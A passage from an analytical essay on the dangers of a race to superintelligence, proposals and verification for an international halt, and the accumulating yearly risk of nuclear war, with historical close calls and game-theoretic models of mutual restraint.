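| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

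The first revision makes a race more dangerous, but the race is still a prisoner's dilemma. Only the last row is a trust dilemma. The conclusion therefore depends on doubts about domination and on the gains from cooperation. Katzke and Futerman reach the same conclusion for a different reason. They think a state racing alone would also face war, loss of control and tyranny.

Advocates of racing face a dilemma, because trying to build superintelligence first is very dangerous if it would bring domination, and there is less to gain if it wouldn't. But a government might expect a large advantage that falls short of domination and never decide to race, while competition between its companies produces superintelligence anyway.

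### Whether a race is under way

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also wrote *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* with Matthew Rendall, who studies international relations. Published in October 2026, it warns that the United States could be overtaken, end up at war, or help create an AI that nobody controls. The three are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that a race would lead to war, because political leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Such leaders would be less likely to attack a rival's project, but also less likely to guard against losing control of their own.

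American racing increases the risk of being overtaken if it provokes a Chinese effort that would not otherwise exist. Rendall and colleagues find little sign of such an effort so far. They do not see the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and China's public statements and actions do not clearly suggest that it wants to reach superintelligence first. They quote AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which have an interest in lighter regulation.

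American policy has been inconsistent too. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI, yet the government has since allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. In 2025, *Against racing to AGI* pointed to modest government spending on advanced AI, researchers still moving between countries, and the many leading models that anyone could download.

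This is fairly good evidence against a secret Chinese crash programme, which would be hard to hide. It is much weaker evidence of what China would do if superintelligence seemed close. Companies can also race when governments do not, as Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, points out in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage et al., 2025). He notes that companies typically gave outside testers a few days or weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier they had sometimes held models back for many months. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies that let them relax their safeguards if competitors did.

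### What a halt would require

The best-known public demand for a halt is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. More than 100,000 people have signed, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The one-sentence statement does not specify how states would enforce a ban.

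Draft agreements are more detailed. *A Narrow Path*, which Andrea Miotti and colleagues published in 2024, proposes a 20-year ban on superintelligence. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty that would prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, well below what companies were already using for their best models. Owners would have to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. An unregistered cluster just under that size would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations. Rendall and colleagues list newer proposals, including the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* and William MacAskill's plan for a global convention.

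Better software would weaken a fixed limit on computing power, just as it would weaken the threat of sabotage. Rendall and colleagues expect superintelligence to become possible eventually on widely available hardware, so a limit can delay it but probably cannot last indefinitely.

Any such agreement would depend on inspections. Katzke and Futerman want a treaty to cover only projects that could lead to superintelligence, because inspecting all AI would expose too many military and commercial secrets. At present these projects need huge data centres, which satellites can see. States could keep these data centres separate from the computers that run military AI, so inspectors would learn less about weapons. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring devices on chips could provide further checks.

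They base this partly on research by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who found that arms control works best when a technology's military and civilian uses are easy to tell apart and it is not integrated into the economy. But Vaynman and Volpe think AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control because it meets neither condition. They would prefer a "cartel" of leading states and companies that makes military systems recognisable, for example by giving them distinct hardware. The two sides disagree about whether inspectors could tell a superintelligence project from a commercial one. This would be hard if a company trained its most advanced models in the same data centres that served its customers.

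*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes how inspectors under the INF Treaty could tell a banned Soviet missile from an identical-looking permitted one by measuring the neutrons from its warheads. Inspectors have no comparable instrument for finding out what harm an AI model could do. Limits on chips and training partly avoid this problem, because inspectors would not have to judge the model itself.

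Supporters of a halt also disagree about enforcement. Katzke and Futerman think the danger of conflict might be enough to make states comply, whereas Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued in 2023 that countries should be willing to bomb an illegal data centre. *Against racing to AGI* predicts that enforcement would have to be very strong and suggests severe economic sanctions as a starting point. A moratorium backed by air strikes would resemble MAIM, but with agreed rules about what counts as a violation.

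States could also make restraint more rewarding. The Non-Proliferation Treaty offers countries without nuclear weapons access to civilian nuclear technology, and an AI treaty could similarly share the benefits of safer systems. Rendall and colleagues think rivals could share safety research even if they agreed on nothing else, since no state gains when another loses control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

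### The case for staying ahead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential case for racing in his June 2024 essays *Situational Awareness*. He argued that superintelligence could let an authoritarian state dominate the world permanently, so the democracies had to build it first. He also thought a lead would make the technology safer, because a country with a year's lead, unlike one with only a month's, could spend six months on safety and still finish first. In his view, the United States could then use its lead to negotiate an international safety regime.

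If someone is going to build superintelligence anyway, a careful leader with time to spare is better than a close race. But Rendall and colleagues note that Aschenbrenner's plan works only if China neither attacks before the United States succeeds nor resists American terms afterwards. The American government must also be willing to give up part of its lead for safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration would do so. The lead might also shrink, because a rival that sees the United States racing has more reason to speed up.

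Another argument for racing is that a pause would let the least careful developer take the lead. If ten developers could build superintelligence and each had an independent 10 percent chance of ignoring a pause, there would be a 65 percent chance that at least one went ahead. This argument is strong against a pause by a few responsible companies, but weaker against a treaty that controls the supply of chips, because a developer that wanted to continue would still have to get the chips.

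A pause would also delay the benefits of advanced AI, which might include cures for many diseases. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence could prevent a third of those deaths, each year of delay would mean 20 million more deaths. Even counting only people alive today, a one-year delay would save more lives than it lost if it cut the risk of human extinction by more than a quarter of a percentage point. A ten-year delay would have to cut the risk by about two and a half points. Delay is therefore easy to justify if the risk is high and researchers would use the time well, but much harder to justify if the risk is already tiny.

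Advocates of racing reply that researchers need advanced models to learn how to control them, so slowing AI also slows safety research. *Against racing to AGI* accepts that this may be partly true. But if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it. Tests for dangerous abilities are also of little use if competition keeps a developer from stopping when a model fails them. Better control of AI would not avert a preventive war or stop a dictator from misusing a system that works perfectly.

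Nobody knows how likely loss of control is. Rendall and colleagues cite Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence in 2023 and found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. If the chance of losing control in Katzke and Futerman's example were 1 percent instead of 10 percent, the United States might not stop racing even with fairly good inspections. The case against racing would then depend mainly on the risks of war and tyranny.

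### Whether a faster arrival would be safer

The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when governments know something important is coming but cannot tell how far their rivals have progressed. She compares it to 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union misjudged each other in repeated crises. A shorter period of uncertainty would give governments fewer chances to make such mistakes. Once AGI existed, rivals could use it to simulate how a blockade or sanctions might escalate, and so understand each other better.

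Kreps wants development to be fast but open enough for governments to follow one another's progress. She admits that openness creates its own prisoner's dilemma, since a state that reveals its progress may lose out to one that hides it. A race would make that problem worse by giving everyone more to hide. Her argument therefore supports transparency better than it supports racing.

She also assumed in 2025 that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, which would mean a long period of uncertainty. In the same volume, Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 AI would do almost every valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is closer to the truth, the period will be short even if nobody hurries, and governments will have less time to agree on how to share information. AGI would not end the uncertainty either, because each rival would then want to know how close the other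 was to superintelligence.

### Diplomacy in late 2026

Governments have so far issued appeals and voluntary commitments. On 16 September 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned that voluntary pauses would not solve the problem if they were isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Five days later, leaders from more than twenty countries called for stronger human oversight of the most advanced AI. France did not sign, as Le Monde Informatique reported in *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*.

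The same month, President Trump brought together technology executives, who signed an agreement based mainly on self-regulation. According to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026), executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to continue at full speed.

On 9 November, Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* also lists ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral, and four research and civil-society groups as signatories. The signatories agreed that no state, company or international organisation could manage all the risks alone, according to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety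 and security* (2026).

Signatories of the Paris Call promised shutdown mechanisms, outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. But the agreement sets no deadlines or common risk limits, and the French safety group CeSIA said it lacked enforcement power, as Stanciuc reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The agreement remains open to new signers, but it cannot reassure the two leading AI powers about each other unless they join.

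Guterres made a more ambitious request on 23 November, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados. He urged UN members to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. They could start by agreeing on safety measures, testing and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). Participants also proposed regional pools of AI chips to give poorer countries a basic level of computing power, as Xinhua reported in *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

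The next day, Guterres told the Security Council that countries needed common ways to evaluate and verify the risks of the most advanced systems. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reported that he wanted to build cooperation through a UN scientific panel that gives all countries the same evidence and a UN forum where each has a voice. His proposal is much weaker than a ban on superintelligence, but common tests would help governments judge when such a ban was needed and when it would be safe to lift it.

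## Whether a small yearly risk of nuclear war rules out long-term survival

Unlike a race to superintelligence, which would end at some point whoever won, nuclear deterrence has to work every year for as long as the weapons exist. Robert McNamara came to believe that "the indefinite combination of human fallibility and nuclear weapons will destroy nations". James Schlesinger, a later defence secretary, expected the United States to need its deterrent "more or less in perpetuity". Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer who helped invent public-key cryptography, argued in *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA* (2020) that the choice between these views depends on the yearly risk of nuclear war.

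McNamara's claim is the strongest survival-based argument against deterrence because it could be true even if threats restrain leaders in almost every crisis and most leaders are careful. All leaders are imperfect, and a single failure could prevent long-term survival.

### How yearly risks accumulate

If the yearly risk of nuclear war is always $p$, the chance of lasting $T$ years without one is

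$$(1-p)^T$$

| Yearly risk | 10 years | 100 years | 1,000 years | Years until the odds are even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 1 in 23,000 | 69 |
| 2% | 82% | 13% | 1 in 600 million | 34 |

A 1 percent yearly risk of nuclear war hardly matters to a president with four years in office, who has a 96 percent chance of leaving before a war starts. A child born today who lives to 85 would have a 57 percent chance of seeing one.

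No constant risk, however small, leaves any chance of lasting for ever. Eubanks (2008), in *Survival Strategies*, worked out what would. If the risk in year $n$ is $p_n$, the chance of lasting indefinitely is the product of all the yearly chances of survival:

$$(1-p_1)(1-p_2)(1-p_3)\cdots$$

The chance of surviving for ever stays above zero only if the yearly risks add up to a finite total. A risk that starts at 1 percent a year and halves every decade meets this condition. The first decade contributes 10 percentage points, the second 5 and the third 2.5, and the total never exceeds 20. The chance of surviving for ever is then about 82 percent, the same as if the risk stayed at 1 percent for 20 years and then fell to zero.

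The yearly risk can also fall too slowly to allow permanent survival. If it were 1 percent in the first year, half that in the second, a third of it in the third and so on, the sum of the yearly risks would grow without limit and disaster would eventually be certain. Yet the chance of lasting a million years would still be about 87 percent. The eventual certainty of disaster therefore matters much less than how fast the risks accumulate over the next few centuries.

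Eubanks also describes how keeping independent copies can make risk fall. Someone who adds one hard drive a year and replaces any that break has a 29 percent chance of keeping the data forever, even if half of all drives fail every year. But any constant risk of losing all the copies at once reduces that chance to zero. Countries are poor backups for one another because smoke from a nuclear war would cross borders.

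### Where the estimates come from

Hellman's first analysis, published in 2008, covered a single route to war, a new crisis over Cuba. Hellman (2012), in *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*, explained the calculation. He counted three events in 50 years that could have started such a crisis, or 6 percent a year. One of the three did, so he estimated the chance of a crisis at 2 percent a year. To estimate the chance that a crisis would lead to the use of a nuclear weapon, he had only the opinions of people who had lived through 1962. President Kennedy had put the odds of war between one in three and even, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, had put them at about one in a hundred. Hellman chose a range of 10 to 50 percent, giving less weight to Bundy's view because American officials had not known about the nuclear torpedoes on Soviet submarines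 or the battlefield nuclear weapons in Cuba.

Hellman estimated the risk at 0.02 to 0.5 percent a year after including the last step, from first use to full-scale war. He called this a lower bound because it left out every other route to war. The top of the range is 25 times the bottom, and the whole difference comes from the two steps that have no data.

Hellman later preferred a simpler method, which he described in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2021). He reasoned that 10 percent a year must be too high, because the world would have needed extraordinary luck to survive 66 years of deterrence. He thought 0.1 percent was too low, because at one major crisis every 66 years, a thousand years would include about fifteen, and at least one would probably end in nuclear war. He settled on about 1 percent, with a range of 0.3 to 3 percent. The lower limit depends on how dangerous the Cuban crisis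 was. One such crisis every 66 years implies a yearly risk of 0.5 percent if Kennedy's odds of one in three were right, but only 0.015 percent if Bundy was right. Reaching 1 percent also requires counting smaller crises and accidents.

The other main method is to ask people. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports a Forecasting Research Institute survey on the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The median answer was 5 percent among 110 nuclear experts, 10 percent among 401 members of the public and 1 percent among 41 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting contests. Respondents with higher estimates cited conflicts between nuclear powers, the spread of nuclear weapons and the decline of arms control. Those with lower estimates cited the record since 1945 and restraint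 from mutual assured destruction.

Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions that resolve within six months, so their skill may not extend to forecasts for 2045. Experts' long-range forecasts are hard to check too. In a 2005 survey for US Senator Richard Lugar, which Williams and colleagues also report, the median expert put the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years at 20 percent. No attack occurred, but this does little to show that the forecast was wrong, since it implied an 80 percent chance of no attack.

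The estimate of a 2 percent yearly risk of nuclear war that circulated in 2026 comes from David Gross, who shared the 2004 Nobel Prize in Physics. He ended a March lecture in Erlangen by saying that humanity's half-life was about 35 years, according to Scientific American's *Why game theory could be critical in a nuclear war* (2026). He later said in an interview published as Scientific American's *Nuclear war may keep humanity from finding a ‘theory of everything’* that twentieth-century experts had put the risk at 1 percent. He doubled it because arms control treaties had lapsed, more states were gaining or seeking nuclear weapons, and Russia was at war in Europe. NDTV's *David Gross warns of a 35-year existential threat* quotes him calling the result "a crude estimate". He repeated it in July in the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings' *Appeal Nuclear Disarmament* (2026).

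Gross sometimes calls 35 years the average time left. At a yearly risk of 2 percent, the chance of a nuclear war reaches 50 percent after about 35 years, but the average time until one is 50 years. More importantly, he had no new data or model. His reasons for thinking the risk has risen are sensible, but they do not show that it has doubled, and his starting figure of 1 percent was itself a judgement.

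| Estimate | Event | Yearly risk | Chance of a century without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lugar survey, 2005 | Any nuclear attack | 2.2% | 11% |
| Hellman, 2008 | Full-scale war after a crisis over Cuba | 0.02–0.5% | 61–98% |
| Hellman, 2021 | Major nuclear war | 0.3–3% | 5–74% |
| Williams and colleagues, experts | More than 10 million deaths | 0.25% | 78% |
| Williams and colleagues, superforecasters | More than 10 million deaths | 0.05% | 95% |
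| Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings, Gross | Nuclear war | 2% | 13% |

Some of the spread in estimates comes from asking about different events, since a single bomb is likelier than a war that kills millions. But people disagree just as much when they answer the same question. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) collected 36 experts' estimates of how imaginary crises in 2029 might escalate. Their estimates of the chance that one crisis with China would end in nuclear strikes on an American state differed by twenty orders of magnitude. If that crisis happened once a second, the highest estimate would imply a wait of about eleven seconds for such an attack, and the lowest a wait of more than 2,000 times the age of the universe.

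Modest disagreements can grow this large because people multiply the chances of several steps. Someone who gives each of five steps a 10 percent chance gets an overall chance of 1 in 100,000, while someone who gives each step 1 percent gets 1 in 10 billion. The participants also disagreed about which steps a crisis would go through. Nuclear specialists were no more or less worried than professional forecasters.

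### A submarine, a satellite and a research rocket

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American forces were hunting the Soviet submarine B-59, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to the National Security Archive (2022), when the submarine surfaced that night to recharge its batteries, planes flew 20 to 30 metres above its conning tower, shone searchlights on it and fired their cannons past it. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought that war had begun. He called for an urgent dive and told the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway down. Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, was still on the tower and saw that the Americans were signalling rather than attacking. He calmed Savitsky down, and the order to prepare the torpedo never reached the officer in charge of it.

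This famous account rests on limited evidence. Arkhipov spoke about that night in public only once, in 1997, and did not mention the nuclear torpedo or his own role. The details come from men who were elsewhere on the submarine and from the commander of a different one. Hellman gives another version, in which the captain lost his temper while the submarine was still underwater, in heat of about 50 degrees Celsius, and others calmed him before it surfaced. Hellman considers 25 percent a reasonable estimate of the chance that the crew would have fired the torpedo, because one of the two officers involved wanted to use it, but this is little more than a guess.

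On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Relations were already tense because a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a command bunker near Moscow, had minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He reported a false alarm. He reasoned that a real attack would surely involve far more than five missiles, and he did not fully trust the new system. He was right. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the false alarm. Tegmark (2015) notes in *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* that a computer in Petrov's place would have followed protocol and passed on the warning. Petrov's superiors might also have doubted the warning, so nobody knows how close the Soviet Union came to launching its missiles.

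The third case happened in a much calmer time, on 25 January 1995, when scientists in northern Norway launched a rocket to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but the message did not reach the radar crews, who thought the rocket might be a missile from an American submarine. President Boris Yeltsin's aides activated the briefcase from which he could authorise a nuclear strike. Within minutes, it was clear the rocket was not heading for Russia. Some specialists doubt that Yeltsin came close to ordering a strike, and he had little reason to expect an American attack. A Soviet leader who saw the same radar track in October 1962 might have been much harder to reassure.

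### What Sagan and Waltz made of the close calls

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, searched American military records for such incidents and published the results in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). Two years later, he and Kenneth Waltz set out their disagreement in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: A Debate*.

Sagan drew on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another will eventually fail in ways that nobody planned for. Extra safeguards can create new dangers. In the 1960s, the US Air Force kept a bomber with nuclear weapons circling near its warning radar at Thule in Greenland, so that if contact with the base was lost, the crew could report whether it had been destroyed. In January 1968 the bomber on duty crashed a few miles from the base. If one of its hydrogen bombs had exploded,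 the United States would have lost contact with both the base and the bomber, which would have looked like a Soviet attack.

Sagan also thought military organisations learn badly from mistakes because they have reasons to hide them. The Soviet submarine commanders kept the B-59 incident quiet for decades.

Waltz drew the opposite lesson from the same record. He thought the fear of ruin that restrains leaders also makes everyone who handles nuclear weapons careful. A state whose forces can survive an attack does not need to act on an uncertain warning, since it can retaliate later. In his view, the incidents ended safely because people behaved as deterrence theory predicts.

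Waltz's explanation fits Kennedy, who held off from invading Cuba because he feared where it might lead, better than it fits the other cases. Fear of war may make an officer slower to believe a warning, but it cannot stop sunlight from setting off a false alarm in a satellite warning system, and it was not why Arkhipov was aboard B-59 rather than one of the other three submarines. The two superpowers also kept missiles ready to launch within minutes, although Waltz's theory implied they didn't need to.

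Counting incidents cannot settle the dispute, because the count doesn't show how likely each incident was to lead to war. A hundred serious false alarms would have carried a total risk of about 10 percent if each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to war, but only 0.1 percent if each had a 1 in 100,000 chance. In both cases, most likely none of them would have led to war.

Hellman suggests looking at how far each incident progressed towards nuclear war, and compares deterrence to the supersonic airliner Concorde. No passenger had died in a Concorde crash before July 2000, which made it the safest airliner by that measure, but its tyres failed between 10 and 100 times as often as those of slower airliners, and more than a tenth of those failures punctured a fuel tank. In the July 2000 crash, a tyre burst, a tank ruptured, the fuel caught fire and the plane came down. An analyst could have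 seen the danger beforehand from the tyre failures and punctured tanks.

The comparison supports Sagan on how often the first steps towards nuclear war occur, but it is less helpful for the last steps. An engineer can use fires on other aircraft to estimate how often leaking fuel will ignite, but nobody has data on what governments do after a nuclear torpedo sinks a destroyer.

### A record that only survivors can read

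A war that killed everyone would leave no historians, so any historian who looks back will find that humanity has survived, whatever the risk was. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 worlds, half face a 0.1 percent yearly risk of a nuclear war that kills everyone, and half face a 2 percent risk. After 81 years, people would still be alive in about 461 of the safer worlds and 97 of the more dangerous ones. Historians in all 558 would find the same record, with no nuclear war.

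One response is that the surviving historians can learn nothing from the record, since they could not have read any other. In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued that this effect leads people to underestimate the kinds of catastrophe that would have prevented their own existence. Another response is that most of the surviving historians live in the safer worlds, so each should be 83 percent confident of living in one. An example from the philosopher John Leslie supports this second view. A prisoner who survives a firing squad because every marksman misses has good reason to suspect that they missed on purpose, even though he could not have observed any other outcome.

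The puzzle is also much weaker if nuclear war would leave survivors. If one person in five survived, about 45 percent of the people in the more dangerous worlds would have a nuclear war in their past. Nobody in our world does, which is ordinary evidence that the risk has not been very high. This evidence is weak, though, because 81 years without nuclear war are strong evidence only against yearly risks of several percent.

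The list of close calls has the same gap. It contains only incidents that somebody stopped, because an incident that nobody stopped would have become a war. Researchers therefore cannot use the list to calculate how often people stop such incidents. The list probably also leaves out some incidents that people did stop, because governments kept them secret.

### Risks that change from year to year

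The risk of nuclear war has not been constant. Hellman thinks the worst month of the Cuban crisis probably accounted for more than a tenth of all the risk between 1955 and 2021. But unevenness alone has little effect on the chance of survival. One year at 10 percent followed by nine at zero gives a 90 percent chance of getting through the decade, and ten years at 1 percent give about the same chance. The calculation also doesn't require the years to be independent of one another, as long as each year's risk is conditional on everything that has happened before.

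McNamara's conclusion might not hold if the yearly risk of nuclear war kept falling. Governments do learn from scares. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line between their capitals in 1963, after messages had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban crisis. But the risk can also rise again. Hellman (2022), in *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, compared the risk before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine to playing Russian roulette once every fifteen years, and the risk during the war to playing it every year. With a six-chambered revolver, the risk would have risen from about 1 percent to 17 percent a year.

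Three nuclear powers with secure second-strike forces may each still do best by holding back, so Gross goes too far in arguing that mutual assured destruction cannot be stable among three or more. But nine nuclear-armed states form 36 pairs, and every hostile pair adds another chance of a mistake.

Uncertainty about the size of the risk also weakens the pessimistic conclusion. If yearly risks of 0.1 percent and 2 percent seem equally likely, the chance of getting through a century without nuclear war is 52 percent, the average of the 90 percent and 13 percent chances under each risk. Averaging the yearly risks instead, to 1.05 percent, would wrongly give 35 percent. Over a thousand years, the correct answer is 18 percent, whereas the average risk would give less than 1 in 30,000. The longer the period, the more the chance of survival depends on the possibility that the risk is low.

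### Nuclear war without extinction

Eubanks's mathematics applies to permanent losses, and a nuclear war might not be one. The *Nuclear weapons problem profile* puts the chance of a nuclear war in the next hundred years at 20 to 50 percent, but the existential risk (extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers) at about 0.01 percent. On those figures, fewer than one nuclear war in a thousand would end humanity's future.

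Most people who lived through the explosions of a full-scale war between the United States and Russia could still starve. Tegmark cites a climate model in which smoke from such a war cools the main farming regions of the northern hemisphere by about 20 degrees Celsius for two summers, and by about half that a decade later. He concedes that nobody knows how much smoke a war would produce or how high it would rise.

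McNamara claimed that nuclear weapons will destroy nations, and at a yearly risk of 1 percent the formula supports his claim. It gives much less support to the claim that deterrence will lead to human extinction. Gross treats the two claims as one when he calls 35 years the half-life of humanity.

### Comparing deterrence with the alternatives

Getting rid of deterrence would not get rid of the risk. Imagine a disarmed world in which the yearly chance of a major war is 2 percent, and a fifth of such wars turn nuclear because one side rebuilds its weapons. The yearly risk of nuclear war is then

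$$0.02 \times 0.20 = 0.004$$

or 0.4 percent, which leaves a 67 percent chance of getting through a century without one. This is much better than deterrence at Hellman's 1 percent, which leaves 37 percent, but worse than deterrence at the median expert's 0.25 percent, which leaves 78 percent. If 0.4 percent a year never fell, it would also lead to certain disaster eventually. The argument from accumulating risk therefore cannot show by itself that states should disarm. It counts against any arrangement whose risk stays constant, and the choice depends on which arrangement carries less risk and can reduce it further.

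The figures for the disarmed world are no more certain than those for deterrence. If the risk of major war were 2 percent a year, a disarmed world would also have an 87 percent chance of at least one major war in a century, though any nuclear war would probably be smaller.

Disarming might itself be dangerous. If it carried a one-off 5 percent risk of nuclear war and then lowered the yearly risk from 1 to 0.4 percent, the reduction would take about nine years to offset the initial risk. If it lowered the yearly risk only from 0.5 to 0.4 percent, that would take about 51 years. A government that plans a few decades ahead could accept the first trade-off, but would accept the second only if it also cared about later generations.

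States could also lower the risk while keeping their nuclear weapons. Williams and colleagues asked experts about six measures, including a secure communications network for the leaders of all nuclear-armed states and reviews of each state's safeguards against accidental or mistaken launches. The median expert thought that all six together would halve the risk of a catastrophe. That would raise the chance of getting through a century without one from 78 to 88 percent, but the risk would still accumulate if it fell no further. To match the example in which humanity has an 82 percent chance of lasting for ever, governments would have to halve the risk again every decade. In 2024 the experts gave the communications network, the measure they favoured most, a 15 percent chance of going ahead.

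## Whether mutual restraint withstands mistakes and exploitation

An agreement that lowered the yearly risk of nuclear war would do little good if it collapsed after the first false alarm or act of cheating. Critics of survival-based frameworks expect that to happen. They accept that both rivals want to survive, but doubt that restraint can be an equilibrium when everyone makes mistakes and some governments would exploit a rival's restraint. Over decades of work on this problem, game theorists have found that restraint can last, but only under conditions that nuclear and AI rivals do not fully meet.

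### How repetition can sustain restraint

Rivals who play a prisoner's dilemma once will both arm. Rivals who face each other every year also have to consider what happens next. Suppose they receive the same payoffs as in the first example, but every year: 3 each for mutual restraint, 2 each for mutual arming, and 4 for arming alone against the victim's 1. If the victim then arms for good, the cheater has gained 1 in the first year and loses 1 in every later year. Let $w$ be how much the state values next year's payoff compared with this year's. The later losses are then worth

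$$w + w^2 + w^3 + \cdots = \frac{w}{1-w}$$

This equals or exceeds the gain of 1 when $w$ is at least one half. A government that values next year at least half as much as this year should therefore show restraint if it expects its rival to do so too.

The political scientist Robert Axelrod called this effect the shadow of the future. Axelrod (2000) explains that it can support cooperation even among egoists, because they do not know when the game will end. If they knew which round was the last, each would arm in that round, since there would be no later round to consider. Restraint in the round before would then earn no reward, and the same reasoning would rule out restraint in every earlier round. A state that expected to win an AI race outright might think it had reached the last round.

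Repeated interaction makes mutual restraint possible but not certain. If both sides arm every year and expect the other to continue, neither gains by stopping alone, so permanent arming is also an equilibrium.

### Retaliation after a mistake

Around 1980, Axelrod invited researchers to submit computer programs that would play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against one another. The winner of both his tournaments was one of the simplest entries, tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever the other player did last. But the programs in those tournaments did not make mistakes. If two states both follow tit-for-tat and A arms by accident in the second year, this happens:

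| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | restrains | arms by mistake | restrains | arms | restrains |
| B | restrains | restrains | arms | restrains | arms |

Each side now punishes the other for its last punishment, and both average 2.5 a year instead of 3. Only another mistake can end this cycle, and it could just as easily lead both to arm every year. If mistaken restraint is as common as mistaken arming, the two will spend only a quarter of their time in mutual restraint in the long run. Making mistakes rarer does not raise that share, because the mistakes that restore mutual restraint become rarer too. If the only mistakes are mistaken arming, both rivals end up arming permanently.

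Forgiveness solves much of this problem. In the early 1990s, the mathematicians Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund simulated populations of players who sometimes erred, and found that a generous version of tit-for-tat did well. This strategy forgives about 30 percent of defections, according to the evolutionary biology site Frozen Evolution. In Discover, Sigmund advised always remembering a good turn and occasionally trying to forgive a bad one.

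With 30 percent forgiveness, a mistake leads to an average of 2.3 further hostile acts before the feud ends, and only 3 percent of feuds include ten or more. A rival that armed every year would get 4 when forgiven and 2 otherwise, or 2.6 on average, which is less than the 3 it would get from restraint. If the victim forgave more than half the time, the rival would get more from arming than from restraint.

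Wu and Axelrod (1995) compared generosity with contrition in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. A contrite player that has armed by mistake accepts one round of retaliation without retaliating in turn. Generosity worked very well against players that had not adapted to mistakes, but contrition worked even better against players that had, because it restored cooperation quickly without the risk of exploitation.

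However, a contrite state has to know that it was at fault. It probably will know if one of its pilots strays across a border, but not if its rival's radar falsely shows an intrusion. The rival then retaliates, the accused state sees an unprovoked attack, and neither thinks it is at fault. Hotlines and inspections help because they let both sides find out what happened.

The order of moves also matters. Most of this research assumes that both players choose at the same time, but states often respond to each other in turn. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* (2022) examined players who take turns, make errors and remember only the last round. Any strategy that kept them cooperating had to include some randomness, and other strategies could gradually displace every such strategy in an evolving population. Two governments are not an evolving population, so the result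 only weakly suggests that no simple rule will keep the peace on its own.

### A mistake that leaves no next round

Forgiveness and contrition can repair the damage from a treaty violation or a border incident, but not from a mistaken nuclear attack that destroys one or both players. The theory of repeated games therefore applies much better to arms-building and crises than to nuclear war.

Forgiveness can still affect how often rivals come close to war. Suppose that only one mistake occurs in 50 years, and that each year with a hostile act carries a 1 in 1,000 risk of nuclear war. The table shows what happens over that period.

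| Both sides' strategy | Years with a hostile act, including the mistake | Total risk of nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Strict tit-for-tat | 50 | 4.9% |
| Generous tit-for-tat, forgiving 30 percent | 3.3 on average | 0.3% |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | 2 | 0.2% |

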